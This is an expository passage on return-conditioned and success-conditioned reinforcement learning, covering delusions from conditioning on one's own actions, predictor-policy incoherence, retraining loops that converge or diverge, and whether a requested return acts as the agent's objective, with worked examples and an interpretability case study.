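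Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any one other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert was six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it was the best as when it was not. A model that treats the agent's pull as the expert's also multiplies the odds by 6, so they double after a failed pull. If all five arms were equally likely to be the best at the start, conditioning on the pull raises the probability for arm 3 from 20 to 33 per cent, while treating the pull as an intervention lowers it to 8 per cent.

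The agent can therefore get stuck on a bad arm however often it fails. Ortega and colleagues print only three runs of each kind, and in one of them an agent that conditioned on its own actions chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a similar bandit with 100 trials for each setting. In the settings where imitation failed, the agent kept pulling its first arm and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 rounds.

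Swamy and colleagues also found a sharp boundary between settings where imitation eventually matched the expert and those where it failed. The odds help explain why. If feedback were right 95 per cent of the time instead of 75, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6, and the agent would usually abandon a bad arm. An expert who makes more mistakes also helps, because each action is then weaker evidence of what the expert knew.

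Developers of self-driving cars have met this problem. Swamy and colleagues report that several groups gave their models a history of past actions and found that the models tended to repeat the last steering, braking or acceleration command. Decision Transformer also receives its own past actions as input, so it can make the same error if the recorded agents had information that the model doesn't receive. A network without memory has no list of past actions to misinterpret, although the current state may still contain traces of them.

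### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues built a task to produce this failure. A padlock has 15 two-position switches, set randomly at the start. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten bits of the code are the same in every game, but the last five vary. The recorded players know the whole code, so they need at most 15 moves. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict games from these records, which list the starting positions, the switches flipped and a marker for success.

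The model can learn the ten fixed bits but not the other five. An agent could still open the lock by trying all 32 settings of the last five switches, which takes 31 flips, but the records contain no such search. Whenever an expert flipped one of those switches, it ended up in the right position, so when the agent flips one, the model infers that it is now in the right position too.

A smaller version with three unknown switches shows the error. If the switches start at 000 and the agent flips each once, it tries 000, 100, 110 and 111. These are four of the eight possible settings, so the lock should have opened in half of all games, but the model gives success a probability close to 100 per cent. The flips would have been good evidence about the code if an expert had made them.

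On the full task, the agent found the code in 16.3 per cent of games. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that flips each of the five unknown switches once and never goes back to one, which would try 6 of the 32 possible settings and succeed about 19 per cent of the time. Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities. It was 1.386, the same as for a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. Further training on the agent's own attempts removed most of this false certainty.

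They suggest that language models make similar errors. A model that can't identify the author of a research paper may generate "Maxwell" as a guess. It then continues the text as if a writer who knew the answer had supplied that name, so its later output stays consistent with the guess.

### The three-card game

The model may also misjudge an action because of what the recorded agents did afterwards. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and it can occur even when the agent sees everything the recorded agents saw.

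In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability one half, whatever the other two cards are. Every other sequence loses. The recorded players chose every card at random, so 800 games divide as follows:

| First card | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 400 | 200 |
| Diamond | 400 | 100 |

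Of the 300 wins, 200 began with a heart. An agent conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time, although opening with a diamond can lead to a guaranteed win.

The agent would in fact get that win. Every recorded win that began with a diamond continued with two more, so the conditioned agent always plays them. An opening diamond is worth 1 to this agent, but the model weighs it by the 25 per cent of games that random players went on to win. Overall, the agent wins two thirds of its games:

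$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

This is much better than the random players' win rate of three eighths, but an agent that judged the diamond by how it would itself play afterwards would win every time.

The problem gets worse as the plan gets longer. If the game had ten rounds and a diamond opening won only with ten diamonds in a row, the conditioned agent would open with a diamond once in 257 games. Adding a few good players to the data doesn't solve the problem either. If one recorded player in ten always played diamonds in the three-round game, the agent would still open with a heart slightly more than half the time, because most players who opened with a diamond did not keep playing diamonds.

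Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much a policy changes when they condition it on success. Russo uses nearly the same comparison, with a different measure of distance, as a sign of improvement. Both readings can hold, because a large change means the conditioned agent plays much better than the recorded players did, which makes those players' later moves a poor guide to how the agent's openings will turn out. Russo's guarantee also applies here, so the only loss is improvement the agent could have made but didn't.

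### How these errors differ from luck

The three-card example also depends on chance. Suppose instead that a player who opened with a heart won whenever the second card was also a heart, with no randomness. The random players would win as often as before, and the conditioned agent would still open with a heart two times in three. But it would then always play a second heart, so it would win every game. Conditioning on success gives equal credit to wins from luck and wins from good later play, although the agent can repeat only the good play.

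| | Luck in the environment | Auto-suggestive delusion | Predictor-policy incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | How chance will turn out | A fact the recorded agent knew | Which policy will choose the later actions |
| When it acts | After the action | Before the action | After the action |
| False inference | Good luck will happen again | The action shows that the fact is favourable | Later play will be as poor as in the records |
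| Resulting behaviour | Too bold | Too bold | Too cautious |
| Does each action's average recorded return correct it? | Yes | No | No |

An agent misled by luck takes a gamble as though it will win. An agent with an auto-suggestive delusion buys the stock, or stops searching for the code, as though it had the expert's information. In predictor-policy incoherence, the agent avoids plans that need several good moves in a row because it predicts that it may play badly later. This has little to do with avoiding risk, since in the card game the agent prefers the heart, which is the riskier choice.

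The last row shows a limit of the repairs for luck. In the recorded card games, agents won half the time after opening with a heart and a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond. An agent that chose the opening with the better average would therefore always play a heart and win only half the time, less often than the conditioned agent. Dynamic programming avoids this mistake because it values the opening diamond by the best continuation. ESPER could also avoid it if its clusters separated whole sequences of cards, since three diamonds have an average return of 1.

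More data or a larger model doesn't correct either error, because the model already predicts the recorded agents correctly. The mistake comes from applying those predictions to a different agent. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of actions and observations, because the expert's hidden knowledge would still determine how often each sequence occurred. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the harm from pooling episodes recorded for different goals would also remain.

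### When the errors do no harm

If the model sees everything the recorded agents used to choose their actions, its own actions can't mislead it about a hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction:

$$P(o\,|\,\theta,a) = P(o\,|\,\theta,\text{do}(a))$$

A trader who could see whether the stock was about to rise would learn nothing more from deciding to buy. Swamy and colleagues point out that the usual simulated robot benchmarks are fully observed in this way, so good scores on them are weak evidence of performance on tasks where the demonstrator knew more than the agent. Ortega and colleagues add that the delusion does little damage when the observations make the hidden fact almost obvious, for example when a camera image shows which task the robot should do.

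Imitation is also safer when the recorded agents had to find things out for themselves. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) finds that agents trained only to imitate can learn to experiment first and then pursue a goal, and can discover causal links that never appeared in their training data. To do this, they must be able to act and see the results at run time. Padlock records from players who had to search for the code might therefore have taught the model to search.

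If the recorded agents did have hidden knowledge, the records alone are generally not enough to correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the agent acts and an expert then shows what it would have done at each step. They describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) avoids the need to query an expert by having the imitator explore the environment. The imitator uses the results to infer the hidden fact in the expert's recorded episodes and later at run time.

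Predictor-policy incoherence can't arise in a task with a single decision, and it does little harm when the recorded agents usually followed their actions with good ones. In a deterministic environment where the state includes everything relevant, an ideal agent achieves any requested return that the data cover, so a misjudged opening move does no harm. In other environments, retraining on the agent's own successful play can reduce the error, as Douglas and colleagues found in tic-tac-toe. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions in the original data.

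## Retraining the agent on its own conditioned behaviour

An agent that can act in its environment can learn in a loop instead of from a fixed log. The program gives the agent a target return and records the resulting episodes. It then labels each step with the return that actually followed and retrains the model on the new episodes. Each round therefore trains the model on the behaviour of the previous round's agent.

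One theoretical result on this loop shows that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy, while another shows that a single round can make an optimal agent worse. Both are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about which episodes the agent learns each request from.

### How the loop chooses its requests

In upside-down reinforcement learning, Srivastava and colleagues draw each new desired return between the average return of the best stored episodes and one standard deviation above that average, so the requested returns rise as the agent's best episodes improve. To evaluate the agent, they request the average, assuming the agent can repeat a return it has already achieved.

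Over 20 training runs per task, this loop beat two standard methods on the fireball-dodging game TakeCover, but it was much slower than competing methods at balancing a double pendulum. When Srivastava and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step, the competing methods became unstable, very slow or failed completely, but upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance.

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, start from a model already trained offline and keep the request fixed at twice an expert's return, which no episode can reach. They fill the store with the best offline episodes, and each new episode then replaces the oldest one, even if the new one is worse. They also replace Decision Transformer's single predicted action with a probability distribution and require a minimum amount of randomness:

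$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad H_\theta \ge \beta$$

Here $J$ is the usual loss for predicting the recorded actions, and $H_\theta$ is the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the action distribution, averaged over the steps in the model's window. In tests on Hopper, a version without this randomness became unstable during online training.

Online Decision Transformer's average score on eight locomotion datasets rose from 69.4 to 75.6 with 200,000 steps of new experience. The score of IQL, a value-based method, rose only from 74.0 to 74.7, so the two finished with about the same score. More than 60 per cent of Online Decision Transformer's gain came from one Hopper dataset, and its scores on HalfCheetah hardly changed.

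On Hopper, performance soon stalled without relabelling, probably because every new episode was then labelled for training with twice the expert's return, however badly it went. The model would learn to repeat what it had just done. Zheng and colleagues also tried requesting a chosen percentile of the stored returns, which is closer to the upside-down method, but the fixed high request did better.

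### Repeating one success event

Douglas and colleagues analyse a simpler loop, in which the agent conditions on the same yes-or-no success event in every round. Their Theorem 3.6 covers tasks with a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. If the initial policy gives every action a positive probability and each round is exact, the policies converge to an optimal one.

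For a task with a single decision, each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,p(\text{success}\,|\,a)^k$$

In Russo's example of two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy. But each round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. After 100 rounds the agent picks the better arm 88 per cent of the time, and after 230 rounds 99 per cent.

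In longer tasks, the last action becomes optimal first, since its chance of success doesn't depend on later choices. The action before it then has a reliable continuation and can become optimal too, and so on back to the start. In the three-card game, the agent opens with a diamond only a third of the time after one round, but it always wins when it does, compared with half the time when it opens with a heart. Each further round therefore doubles the odds of the diamond, so the agent opens with it half the time after the second round, two thirds after the third and 80 per cent after the fourth.

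The published proof describes the best plans as fixed sequences of actions, which is inaccurate when the best next action depends on chance. The backward argument still works if applied to each state separately. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* cites a separate proof that reward-weighted regression, an older method that multiplies action probabilities in the same way, converges to an optimal policy.

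The assumption that every round is exact matters more in practice. If a good action has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each round has 100 episodes, the action is missing from the first round about 90 per cent of the time. A model that fits those episodes perfectly gives the action a probability of zero, so no later round can bring it back. Russo calls this an open problem for repeated success conditioning, which has no built-in way to explore. Online Decision Transformer's minimum entropy is one protection against it.

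### Retraining on the padlock and tic-tac-toe

Retraining also addresses auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of something only the recorded expert knew. In the stock-trading example, the agent buys without knowing whether the price will rise, so half of its purchases lose money. A model retrained on those purchases learns that buying succeeds half the time. Retraining corrects the delusion only if the hidden fact varies independently of the agent's actions while the agent collects the new data.

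In the padlock task, Douglas and colleagues trained the model on its own games, with the failed ones marked as failures. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.386 to 0.177, but the share of locks the agent opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The model learned that its guesses often fail, but learned little about how to search for the code. One likely reason is that the agent seldom flipped a switch back to try another combination, so it had few successful searches to imitate.

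The results in tic-tac-toe were better. Douglas and colleagues first trained a model on all 255,168 possible games. They then had it play a random opponent while conditioned on winning, retrained it on 10,000 of these games, and repeated the process once. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and the scores are averages over four repetitions:

| Training | Conditioned on winning, moves first | Conditioned on winning, moves second | Unconditioned, moves first |
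|---|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.713 | 0.615 | 0.573 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.725 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 0.768 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The conditioned model also got better at moving second, although it always moved first in the retraining games. The gap between the conditioned and unconditioned policies, which Douglas and colleagues use to measure predictor-policy incoherence, did not shrink steadily. When the model moved first, the gap fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts that the gap vanishes only in the limit.

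### How a predictor becomes an optimiser

The last column of the table shows that the loop also raised the score of the unconditioned model, which predicts the next move without being conditioned on winning. Its score rose because it began by predicting typical moves from all possible games and ended by predicting moves from games played to win. At the limit in Theorem 3.6, conditioning on success no longer changes the policy, because the model's unconditioned predictions are already optimal.

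Russo makes the connection to optimisation exact. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the probability of success of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(\theta)$ be its loss when it predicts the actions in successful episodes. Suppose the current model, with parameters $\theta_0$, generated those episodes. Then at $\theta_0$,

$$-\nabla\ell = \frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\,\nabla\rho$$

The left side is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. The right side is the direction in which the success rate rises fastest, multiplied by a positive number. To derive this, one writes the gradient of the success rate as an average over all episodes,

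$$\nabla\rho = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

where $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The failures contribute nothing, so this is the average over successful episodes multiplied by the share of episodes that succeed. That average is exactly the direction that improves the prediction of successful actions.

If the program collects new episodes after every training step, the loop is the same as REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning method that repeatedly adjusts a policy to increase its average reward. If the program takes many training steps on the same episodes, only the first is a REINFORCE step. The later ones move the model towards the success-conditioned version of the policy that generated the data. Russo points out that reusing episodes can be worthwhile because collecting and judging them often takes far more resources than further training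 on them.

Training once on a fixed log fits the model to records that its own behaviour cannot affect. In the retraining loop, each change to the model also changes the next set of records, and selecting the successes pushes those changes in one direction. In this sense, the loop optimises the probability of whatever event counts as success, even though each training step uses an ordinary prediction loss.

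### A loop that makes an optimal agent worse

The guarantee fails when the agent has several goals and the program reuses each episode for whichever goal it reached. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple task in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022). The agent takes a single action to try to reach its goal, which is equally likely to be state 0 or state 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise to the other state. The best policy is to take the action that matches the goal, which succeeds with probability $\alpha$.

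Suppose that $\alpha = 0.6$ and the agent already follows the best policy. In 1,000 episodes it takes each action 500 times:

| Goal and action | Ended in state 0 | Ended in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 0, action 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Goal 1, action 1 | 200 | 300 |

Relabelling turns all 500 episodes that ended in state 0 into examples of how to reach state 0. Of these, 300 used action 0 and 200 used action 1. The retrained agent therefore takes the right action only 60 per cent of the time, and its success rate is

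$$0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.4 = 0.52$$

One round of retraining lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.52. Further rounds leave it at 0.52, because the agent still takes each action half the time overall and so the same calculation applies. An agent that starts with random actions also reaches this rate after one round and stays there.

The loss in this task is $(2\alpha-1)(1-\alpha)$. It is zero when the actions have no effect ($\alpha = 0.5$) or always work ($\alpha = 1$), and it is largest at $\alpha = 0.75$, where the success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.625. Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that if two goals need different actions in the same state with one step left, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the policies cannot converge to the best one, even with more data and more rounds.

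Srivastava and colleagues had acknowledged that relabelled episodes show that an action can fulfil a command, but that in a stochastic environment it may not be the best action for that command. Štrupl and colleagues also note that Schmidhuber's original proposal reserved this kind of loop for deterministic environments.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the failure by dividing each round into two steps. The first step averages the agent's policies for its different goals into a single policy, because relabelling ignores which goal the agent was pursuing. The second step raises the probability of actions that tend to reach the given goal. The second step always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs. They prove that in some tasks, each round makes the agent worse.

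The averaging does the most harm when the agent passes through the same states for different goals but needs to act differently in them. It has no effect if the agent visits separate parts of the environment for each goal, and it can help if the goals require similar actions, since each goal then has more data. In a navigation task with two goals, Eysenbach and colleagues requested one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent learned to reach the common goal almost optimally but did badly on the rare one, because the average policy mostly took actions meant for the common goal.

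### Separate goals or shared data

The number of goals might explain the conflict, since Theorem 3.6 covers one success event and the counterexamples involve two or more. Eysenbach and colleagues confirm that if the agent always pursues the same outcome while it collects data, exact rounds lead to the best policy for that outcome, because there is nothing to average.

But an agent can learn several goals safely if it learns each one only from episodes in which it aimed for that goal and reached it. In the task with two states, the agent would learn to reach state 0 from the 300 episodes in which it aimed for state 0 and reached it, but not from the 200 in which it reached state 0 while aiming for state 1. An optimal agent took action 0 in all 300, so it stays optimal. An agent that starts with random actions improves in every round. Each round multiplies the odds of the right action by 0.6/0.4,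 or 1.5, so the agent chooses it 60 per cent of the time after one round, 77 per cent after three and 98 per cent after ten.

With shared data, the agent gains the same factor of 1.5 in each round, but the averaging returns the odds to even before the next round, so the gains never accumulate. The conflict between the two sets of results therefore comes from sharing data between goals, and having several goals matters only because it makes sharing possible.

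*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that if training uses only segments that run to the end of an episode and reach the goal the agent was pursuing, the loop becomes reward-weighted regression and so converges to the best policy. But this restriction discards every episode that missed its goal, and learning from failed attempts was one of the main attractions of relabelling.

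Eysenbach and colleagues offer a remedy that keeps all the data. It trains a second model, $\pi_N$, to predict the agent's actions without knowing the goal $e$. It then uses the ratio of the two predictions to adjust the agent's previous policy $\beta$ for that goal:

$$\tilde\pi(a|s,e) \propto \frac{\pi(a|s,e)}{\pi_N(a|s)}\,\beta(a|s,e)$$

In the two-state task, the retrained model gives the right action a probability of 0.6 and $\pi_N$ gives it 0.5, so the ratio is 1.2. The ratio for the wrong action is 0.8. The previous policy never took the wrong action, so that action's probability remains zero and the agent stays optimal. To guarantee convergence in general, the method must also discard episodes collected for one goal if the policy for the other goal would have behaved very differently.

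On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, this correction improved the median result by only 3 per cent. The median improvement was 149 per cent when Eysenbach and colleagues made the initial actions very uneven, and 62 per cent when they made the mix of goals very uneven. Sharing data therefore does harm performance, but the harm is hard to see on the usual benchmarks because they are fairly balanced.

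Relabelling causes a similar problem with policy gradients. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) describes updates that weight each action by how much more or less likely it has become since the agent took it. The agent chose the action when asked for a high return, but relabelling makes the program compute the old probability as if the agent had been asked for the return it actually achieved. This makes the weights unreliable and training unstable. Removing relabelling made training more stable and improved its results, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found with the supervised loss.

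### Where the practical loops stand

Neither of the practical loops exactly matches the case with guaranteed convergence, because both relabel every episode they train on. Upside-down reinforcement learning comes close in some tasks. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* considers a task in which every return is 0 or 1. A store that keeps the best episodes gradually fills with returns of 1, and the program then always requests 1. Eventually, the agent achieved the requested return in every training episode, so the loop becomes reward-weighted regression.

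Online Decision Transformer is always conditioned on the same target, twice the expert's return, which no episode ever reaches. In the exact theory, the agent's response to this target would be undefined, so Theorem 3.6 can't explain the agent's gains. The gains must depend on how the network generalises from the returns in its training data to the higher target. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the retraining loop converges.

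Zheng and colleagues found that the retraining loop made the agent less responsive to requests. On Hopper, the offline model's return rose with the requested return, up to a certain level. After online training, its return stopped rising once the request reached about an eighth of that level, and nearly every request above that point produced similar behaviour. They explain that the new episodes all come from one request, but relabelling attaches them to many different returns, so the model learns to behave in much the same way for all of those returns.

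### Environments that are nearly deterministic

In a deterministic environment, sharing data between goals does no harm, because an episode that reached a goal contains actions that will reach it again. The loop then converges to the best policy. Real environments usually involve some randomness, so it matters whether this convergence guarantee breaks down suddenly or gradually as randomness increases.

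*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* proves that the agent's success rate is close to the best achievable after any finite number of rounds if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In the task with two states, for example, the loop reaches a success rate of 0.980 at $\alpha = 0.99$, where the optimum is 0.99. The paper proves a similar result for the limit of infinitely many rounds in two special cases, one of which is a deterministic environment with a single best policy.

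The paper gives an example of a more random environment near which a slight change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. The policies can also change abruptly, even near deterministic environments, because the retrained policy is a ratio of two probabilities. If both are close to zero, a tiny change in either can alter the ratio completely. Near a deterministic environment, these changes have little effect on the success rate because they affect only commands the agent could hardly ever fulfil or situations it hardly ever reaches.

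Regularisation removes much of this instability. The paper studies a version of the loop that mixes some uniformly random behaviour into the policy after each round, as a simple stand-in for Online Decision Transformer's minimum entropy. Every action then keeps a positive probability, and the result for infinitely many rounds holds without the special conditions. However, the random behaviour lowers performance somewhat. If 10 per cent of the behaviour is random in the two-state task with $\alpha = 1$, the agent takes the wrong action 5 per cent of the time. Regularisation also doesn't correct the error from shared data. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the same mixing lowers the probability of the right action from 60 to 59 per cent.

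### An exact return and an average return

Even when the loop converges, it may converge to the wrong behaviour if the success event is a particular return. Suppose action A gives a return of 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for an average of 3. Action B gives 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 8, for an average of 8.4. The agent starts by choosing each half the time, and every round conditions on a return of exactly 10, using only the episodes that earned it:

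| Rounds | Probability of action A | Chance of earning exactly 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0% | 5.70 |
| 1 | 60% | 26.0% | 5.16 |
| 3 | 77% | 27.7% | 4.23 |
| 10 | 98% | 29.8% | 3.09 |

Each round makes a return of 10 more likely, as the theorem implies, but lowers the average return. The loop optimises the probability of earning 10, so a return of 0 counts the same as a return of 8. A single round does limited damage here, but after repeated rounds the agent chooses the worse action almost every time.

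A store of the best episodes can cause the same problem. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* describes tasks in which a moderate return is easy to achieve, but a high return is unlikely even with the best actions, and a failed attempt at it earns very little. The few lucky high returns stay in the store and raise the returns requested next, so the agent keeps attempting high returns and its average return may fall.

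Russo's method labels each episode a success at random, with probability proportional to its return, which changes what the loop optimises. Dividing returns by 10 to get these probabilities gives action A a 30 per cent chance of success and action B an 84 per cent chance. Each round then multiplies the odds of action B by 2.8, and the average return approaches 8.4. But success no longer corresponds to a particular return, so a user of this version cannot request 10 or any other amount.

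## Whether the requested return is the system's objective

Repeated retraining can turn a particular return into something the agent optimises, but developers train many return-conditioned agents only once, on a fixed log. These agents can also seem to have an objective, because an agent asked for a return of 80 earns about 80, and when asked for 40 it seems to do worse on purpose.

An objective, in the sense meant here, is a result for the sake of which a system chooses its actions. If another action would bring the result about more reliably, a system with that objective would tend to switch to it. The argument that the requested return is such an objective has three premises:

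1. Control: changing the number alone changes the agent's behaviour as the user requested.
2. Aim: the agent chooses actions because they bring that return about, and not because they were common in episodes with that label.
3. Generality: control and aim also hold in new situations and for new requests.

### Control, aim and generality

The requested return controls the behavior of some trained agents but not others. Srivastava and colleagues trained two Lunar Lander agents that differed only in their random seed. One achieved returns close to those requested, while the other's returns depended little on the request. Users therefore have to test each trained network for this control.

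It is harder to establish that an agent aims at a return, because it can know which actions accompany the return without aiming at it. Fast marathon runners usually start near the front because organisers put them there. Someone who copies fast runners will also start near the front, whereas someone who aims at a fast time will train. Return conditioning teaches the agent only what accompanied a return. In a deterministic environment that the training data covers well, that is enough to earn the requested return every time, so we can't use success there to distinguish copying from aiming.

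When outcomes depend on chance, an agent conditioned on a return can act differently from one that aims at that return. In the gambling task, the conditioned agent's choices depend on how often the behaviour policy gambled, whereas an agent that aimed at a return of 1 would always take the safe action. The two also differ in the three-card game, which does not rely on luck in the same way. There, the conditioned agent avoids a winning plan that other players usually failed to finish.

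A fair test of whether the requested return is an agent's objective is to compare the agent with a value-based one and see which facts in the training data determine each agent's choice. An ideal value-based agent's choice depends only on the consequences of each action, while a return-conditioned agent's choice also depends on how often the recorded agents took that action. Changing the environment after training and waiting for the agent to adapt would be an unfair test, because a value-based agent would also continue its old actions until it learned new ones.

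The agent's ability to correct itself is the best evidence that the requested return is its objective. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that an agent can often recover from an unexpected event by reacting to the state and reward that follow. If a lucky step brings 3 more reward than usual, the remaining request falls by 3 more than usual, and the agent may slow down. But the program does the subtraction, and the network then imitates episodes in which the smaller amount remained. On the simulated robot Ant, the program subtracted correctly, but Decision Transformer kept collecting reward long after it had met the request.

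Generality has the least support. Requesting a return above the range in the training data often has no further effect or makes the agent perform worse, and return-conditioned agents almost never reach the goal in mazes that require them to join two recorded routes.

For a plain Decision Transformer, control often holds within the range of the data, but aim and generality mostly do not. These tests do not show how a network produces its behaviour. A network that predicts successful episodes might store simple associations or work out what each action leads to.

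### Inside a small Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom (2023) studied how the parts of one small network use the requested return. The task takes place on a grid, where an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Reaching a goal square in the corner earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. Hitting a wall or one of the randomly moving obstacles earns −1. Either event ends the episode. If time runs out first, the agent earns 0.

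Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on this task and kept the episodes from its whole training, so the data included both failures and successes. Bloom then trained Decision Transformers of several sizes on them and chose one with a single layer, two attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and no memory of earlier steps. Its behaviour depended on the request as follows:

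| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

At these three values, the agent earned roughly what Bloom requested, which is good evidence that the request controls the return. But the top row gives some reason to doubt that the agent was aiming for the requested return. The surest way to earn −1 is to walk into a wall, since walls don't move, but the agent avoided walls and failed by hitting obstacles.

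Bloom traced this to the part of the network that processes the view. The network scores each action by adding up contributions from its parts, so Bloom could estimate how much the square directly ahead favoured moving forward over turning right. A wall contributed −3.17, an obstacle 0.14, an empty square 0.27 and the goal 1.42. These contributions arise before the requested return has any influence, so a wall counts against moving forward whatever return is requested.

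Bloom used ablation, replacing the output of one component at a time with its average, to find which components produced the behaviours that did depend on the request. With one attention head ablated, the agent walked into obstacles at a request of 0.9. With the other head ablated, it entered the goal from above at a request of −1, when it should have stayed out. Avoiding the goal from the left depended on the small feed-forward network that follows the heads.

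A system that worked out that reaching the goal would rule out a return of −1 would have no obvious reason to use separate components for the two directions. Bloom's description is closer to a list of rules, each of which uses a requested return and a feature of the view to select an action. In obstacle avoidance, for example, a positive return token pushes the agent forward if a head draws on it. When something stands in the way, that head draws on the view instead, which removes the push and adds one against moving forward.

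Some of these rules are an unintended result of how the environment encodes objects. It codes an obstacle as 6 and a goal as 8, and the network received these codes as quantities, so an obstacle's input value was three quarters of a goal's. Early versions learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the goal as well. Training more often on the last steps of episodes fixed this. Bloom later reported mostly similar results with a better encoding.

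The match was poor between the three values, and the curve of achieved against requested returns was S-shaped. No training episode earned a return between −1 and 0, so failures there mean little. Low positive returns were possible but rare, and when asked for 0.3, the agent earned closer to 0.8, a much more common return in the data. Bloom argued that an exact match is difficult here because a return of 0.3 requires reaching the goal after a particular number of steps, while obstacles get in the way at random.

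A commenter replied that randomness need not prevent calibration. An agent may be unable to arrive in exactly 14 steps, but if it arrives in 10 to 18, the errors can average out. Bloom agreed that this would probably hold with unlimited data. But the actual data contained few examples of low positive returns, and the network lost little by arriving at the wrong time compared with failing altogether. On this account, the agent drifts towards 0.8 because of its training data, and the moving obstacles are a minor factor.

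Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. The network was tiny, and Bloom chose its training settings to make it easy to interpret. It had one layer and received only the current view as input, so it could hardly have planned a route. The study shows that a network can respond sensibly to a requested return without planning, but a larger network might work differently.

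### Three other ways to read the number

Srivastava and colleagues count an agent as successful if it correctly follows a large variety of commands, a standard that doesn't depend on what the agent aims at. Similarly, a passenger who presses 5 in a lift can check whether it stops at the fifth floor without asking whether the fifth floor is the lift's objective. This standard also fits the design, in which the network produces a separate policy for each command.

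The standard is useful because anyone can test it, but it doesn't explain failures. By this standard, an agent that gambles when asked for a return of 1 follows commands poorly, but the standard gives no way to predict that it would gamble. Applying it also requires a separate account of which commands are possible, which Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work for highly random environments. In their own experiments, they trained on segments that ran to the end of an episode, so the agent learned only a subset of the possible commands.

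On another reading, the agent imitates the kind of agent that earned the requested return. This explains much of what aiming for that return can't, including the influence of common actions and why the agent in Bloom's study avoided walls while failing. When the training data come from both beginners and experts, a low request does produce something like a beginner's behavior.

But the conditioned agent imitates episodes, and the behavior in those episodes can differ from how the players who produced them usually behave. All the recorded players in the three-card game chose at random, so the winners were random players too. Yet the conditioned agent wins far more often than they did. It consistently plays the way random players play only when they are lucky, which no player in the data did.

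A third reading places the goal partly in the request and partly in the training data, and it has an exact form. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, gives a proof that multiplying a policy's probabilities by the exponential of a reward, and rescaling, produces the policy with the highest average reward minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. If the "reward" of an action is the logarithm of its chance of leading to the requested return $g$, the result is the ideal return-conditioned policy:

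$$\pi(\cdot|s,g) = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log P_\beta(g|s,a)\big] - \text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\beta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big\}$$

The first term favours actions likely to earn the requested return under the behaviour policy. The second penalises any departure from that policy. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy usually goes left, although going right is eight times as likely to earn the requested return. Always going right scores −2.53 on this measure, because it departs so far from the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy itself scores −2.09, and the conditioned policy scores −1.77, the highest possible.

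This formula predicts the agent's choices well, but that doesn't prove that the agent has this objective. Russo shows that success conditioning also maximises a different quantity, the estimated improvement, under a different limit on departures from the data. Two optimisation problems therefore have the same solution, and the training program sets up neither. In both problems, the request determines which actions become more probable, and the data limit how much more probable they become.

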